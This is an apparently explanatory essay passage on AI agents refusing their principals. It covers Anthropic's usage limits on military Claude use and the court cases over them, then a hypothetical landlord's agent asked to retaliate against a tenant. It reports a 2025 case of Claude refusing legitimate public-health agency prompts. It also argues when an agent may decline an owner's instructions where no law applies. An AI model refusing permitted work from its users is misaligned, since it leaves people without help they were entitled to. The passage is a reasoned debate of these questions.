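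Neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI. The California judge considered free speech, fair procedure and what the statute allowed, while the appeals court considered how much discretion Hegseth had over security risks. Anthropic's limits on targeting and surveillance need different defences. A manufacturer is well placed to say its product isn't reliable enough to choose targets, much as an engineer can refuse to certify a bridge. Anthropic has no special standing to decide whether surveillance law is out of date, although it can still decline to take part.

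The refusal also differed from an agent stopping halfway through a task, because the limits were terms in a contract. Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used Claude. A customer can plan around limits it knows beforehand, but an unexpected refusal can do harm even when the agent means well. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Katsas raised a similar worry at a hearing in May, saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

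### What the agent should do about Carla

The three approaches give Ana's agent different instructions, depending on the law where Carla lives.

| Approach | The law forbids retaliation | The law is silent | The law tells owners to remove tenants who complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience within the law | Decline | Comply | Comply |
| Refusing clear wrongs and asking about the rest | Decline | Ask Ana, and decline if she confirms a clear wrong | Decline if the wrong is clear, otherwise ask |
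| Duties to the people affected | Decline, and perhaps disclose Carla's rights to her | Disclose the real reason, or at least don't invent one | Withdraw if the agent's rules allow it, and don't deceive Carla |

Even an agent that cares only about the law should first ask Ana for her reason. She hasn't given one, and whether refusing to renew a lease counts as retaliation usually depends on the owner's reason. If she meant tenants who abuse the plumber, the agent can treat Carla's renewal like any other.

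If Ana wants Carla out for reporting damp and the law forbids this, the agent should decline to send the letter and tell Ana why. It shouldn't pretend to have sent it, renew the lease without permission or report Ana to the council on its own initiative, because any of these would go beyond withholding its help.

The hardest case is when no law covers the matter and Ana confirms that she wants to punish tenants for reporting damp. The agent has a good argument for declining, because the policy would frighten tenants out of reporting damp, and Ana can still write the letter herself. But someone who thinks an owner may end a lease for any lawful reason will see the agent as a disobedient employee. The supplier could avoid much of this conflict by telling owners, before they buy, that the agent won't penalise tenants for requesting repairs.

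Even if the supplier has built the agent to comply, it shouldn't lie for Ana. Suppose she has no nephew but tells the agent to write that her nephew needs the flat. The agent can leave out the lie, say that Ana has decided not to renew, and give Carla Ana's phone number. Carla can then call to ask why, and Ana will have to answer her directly.
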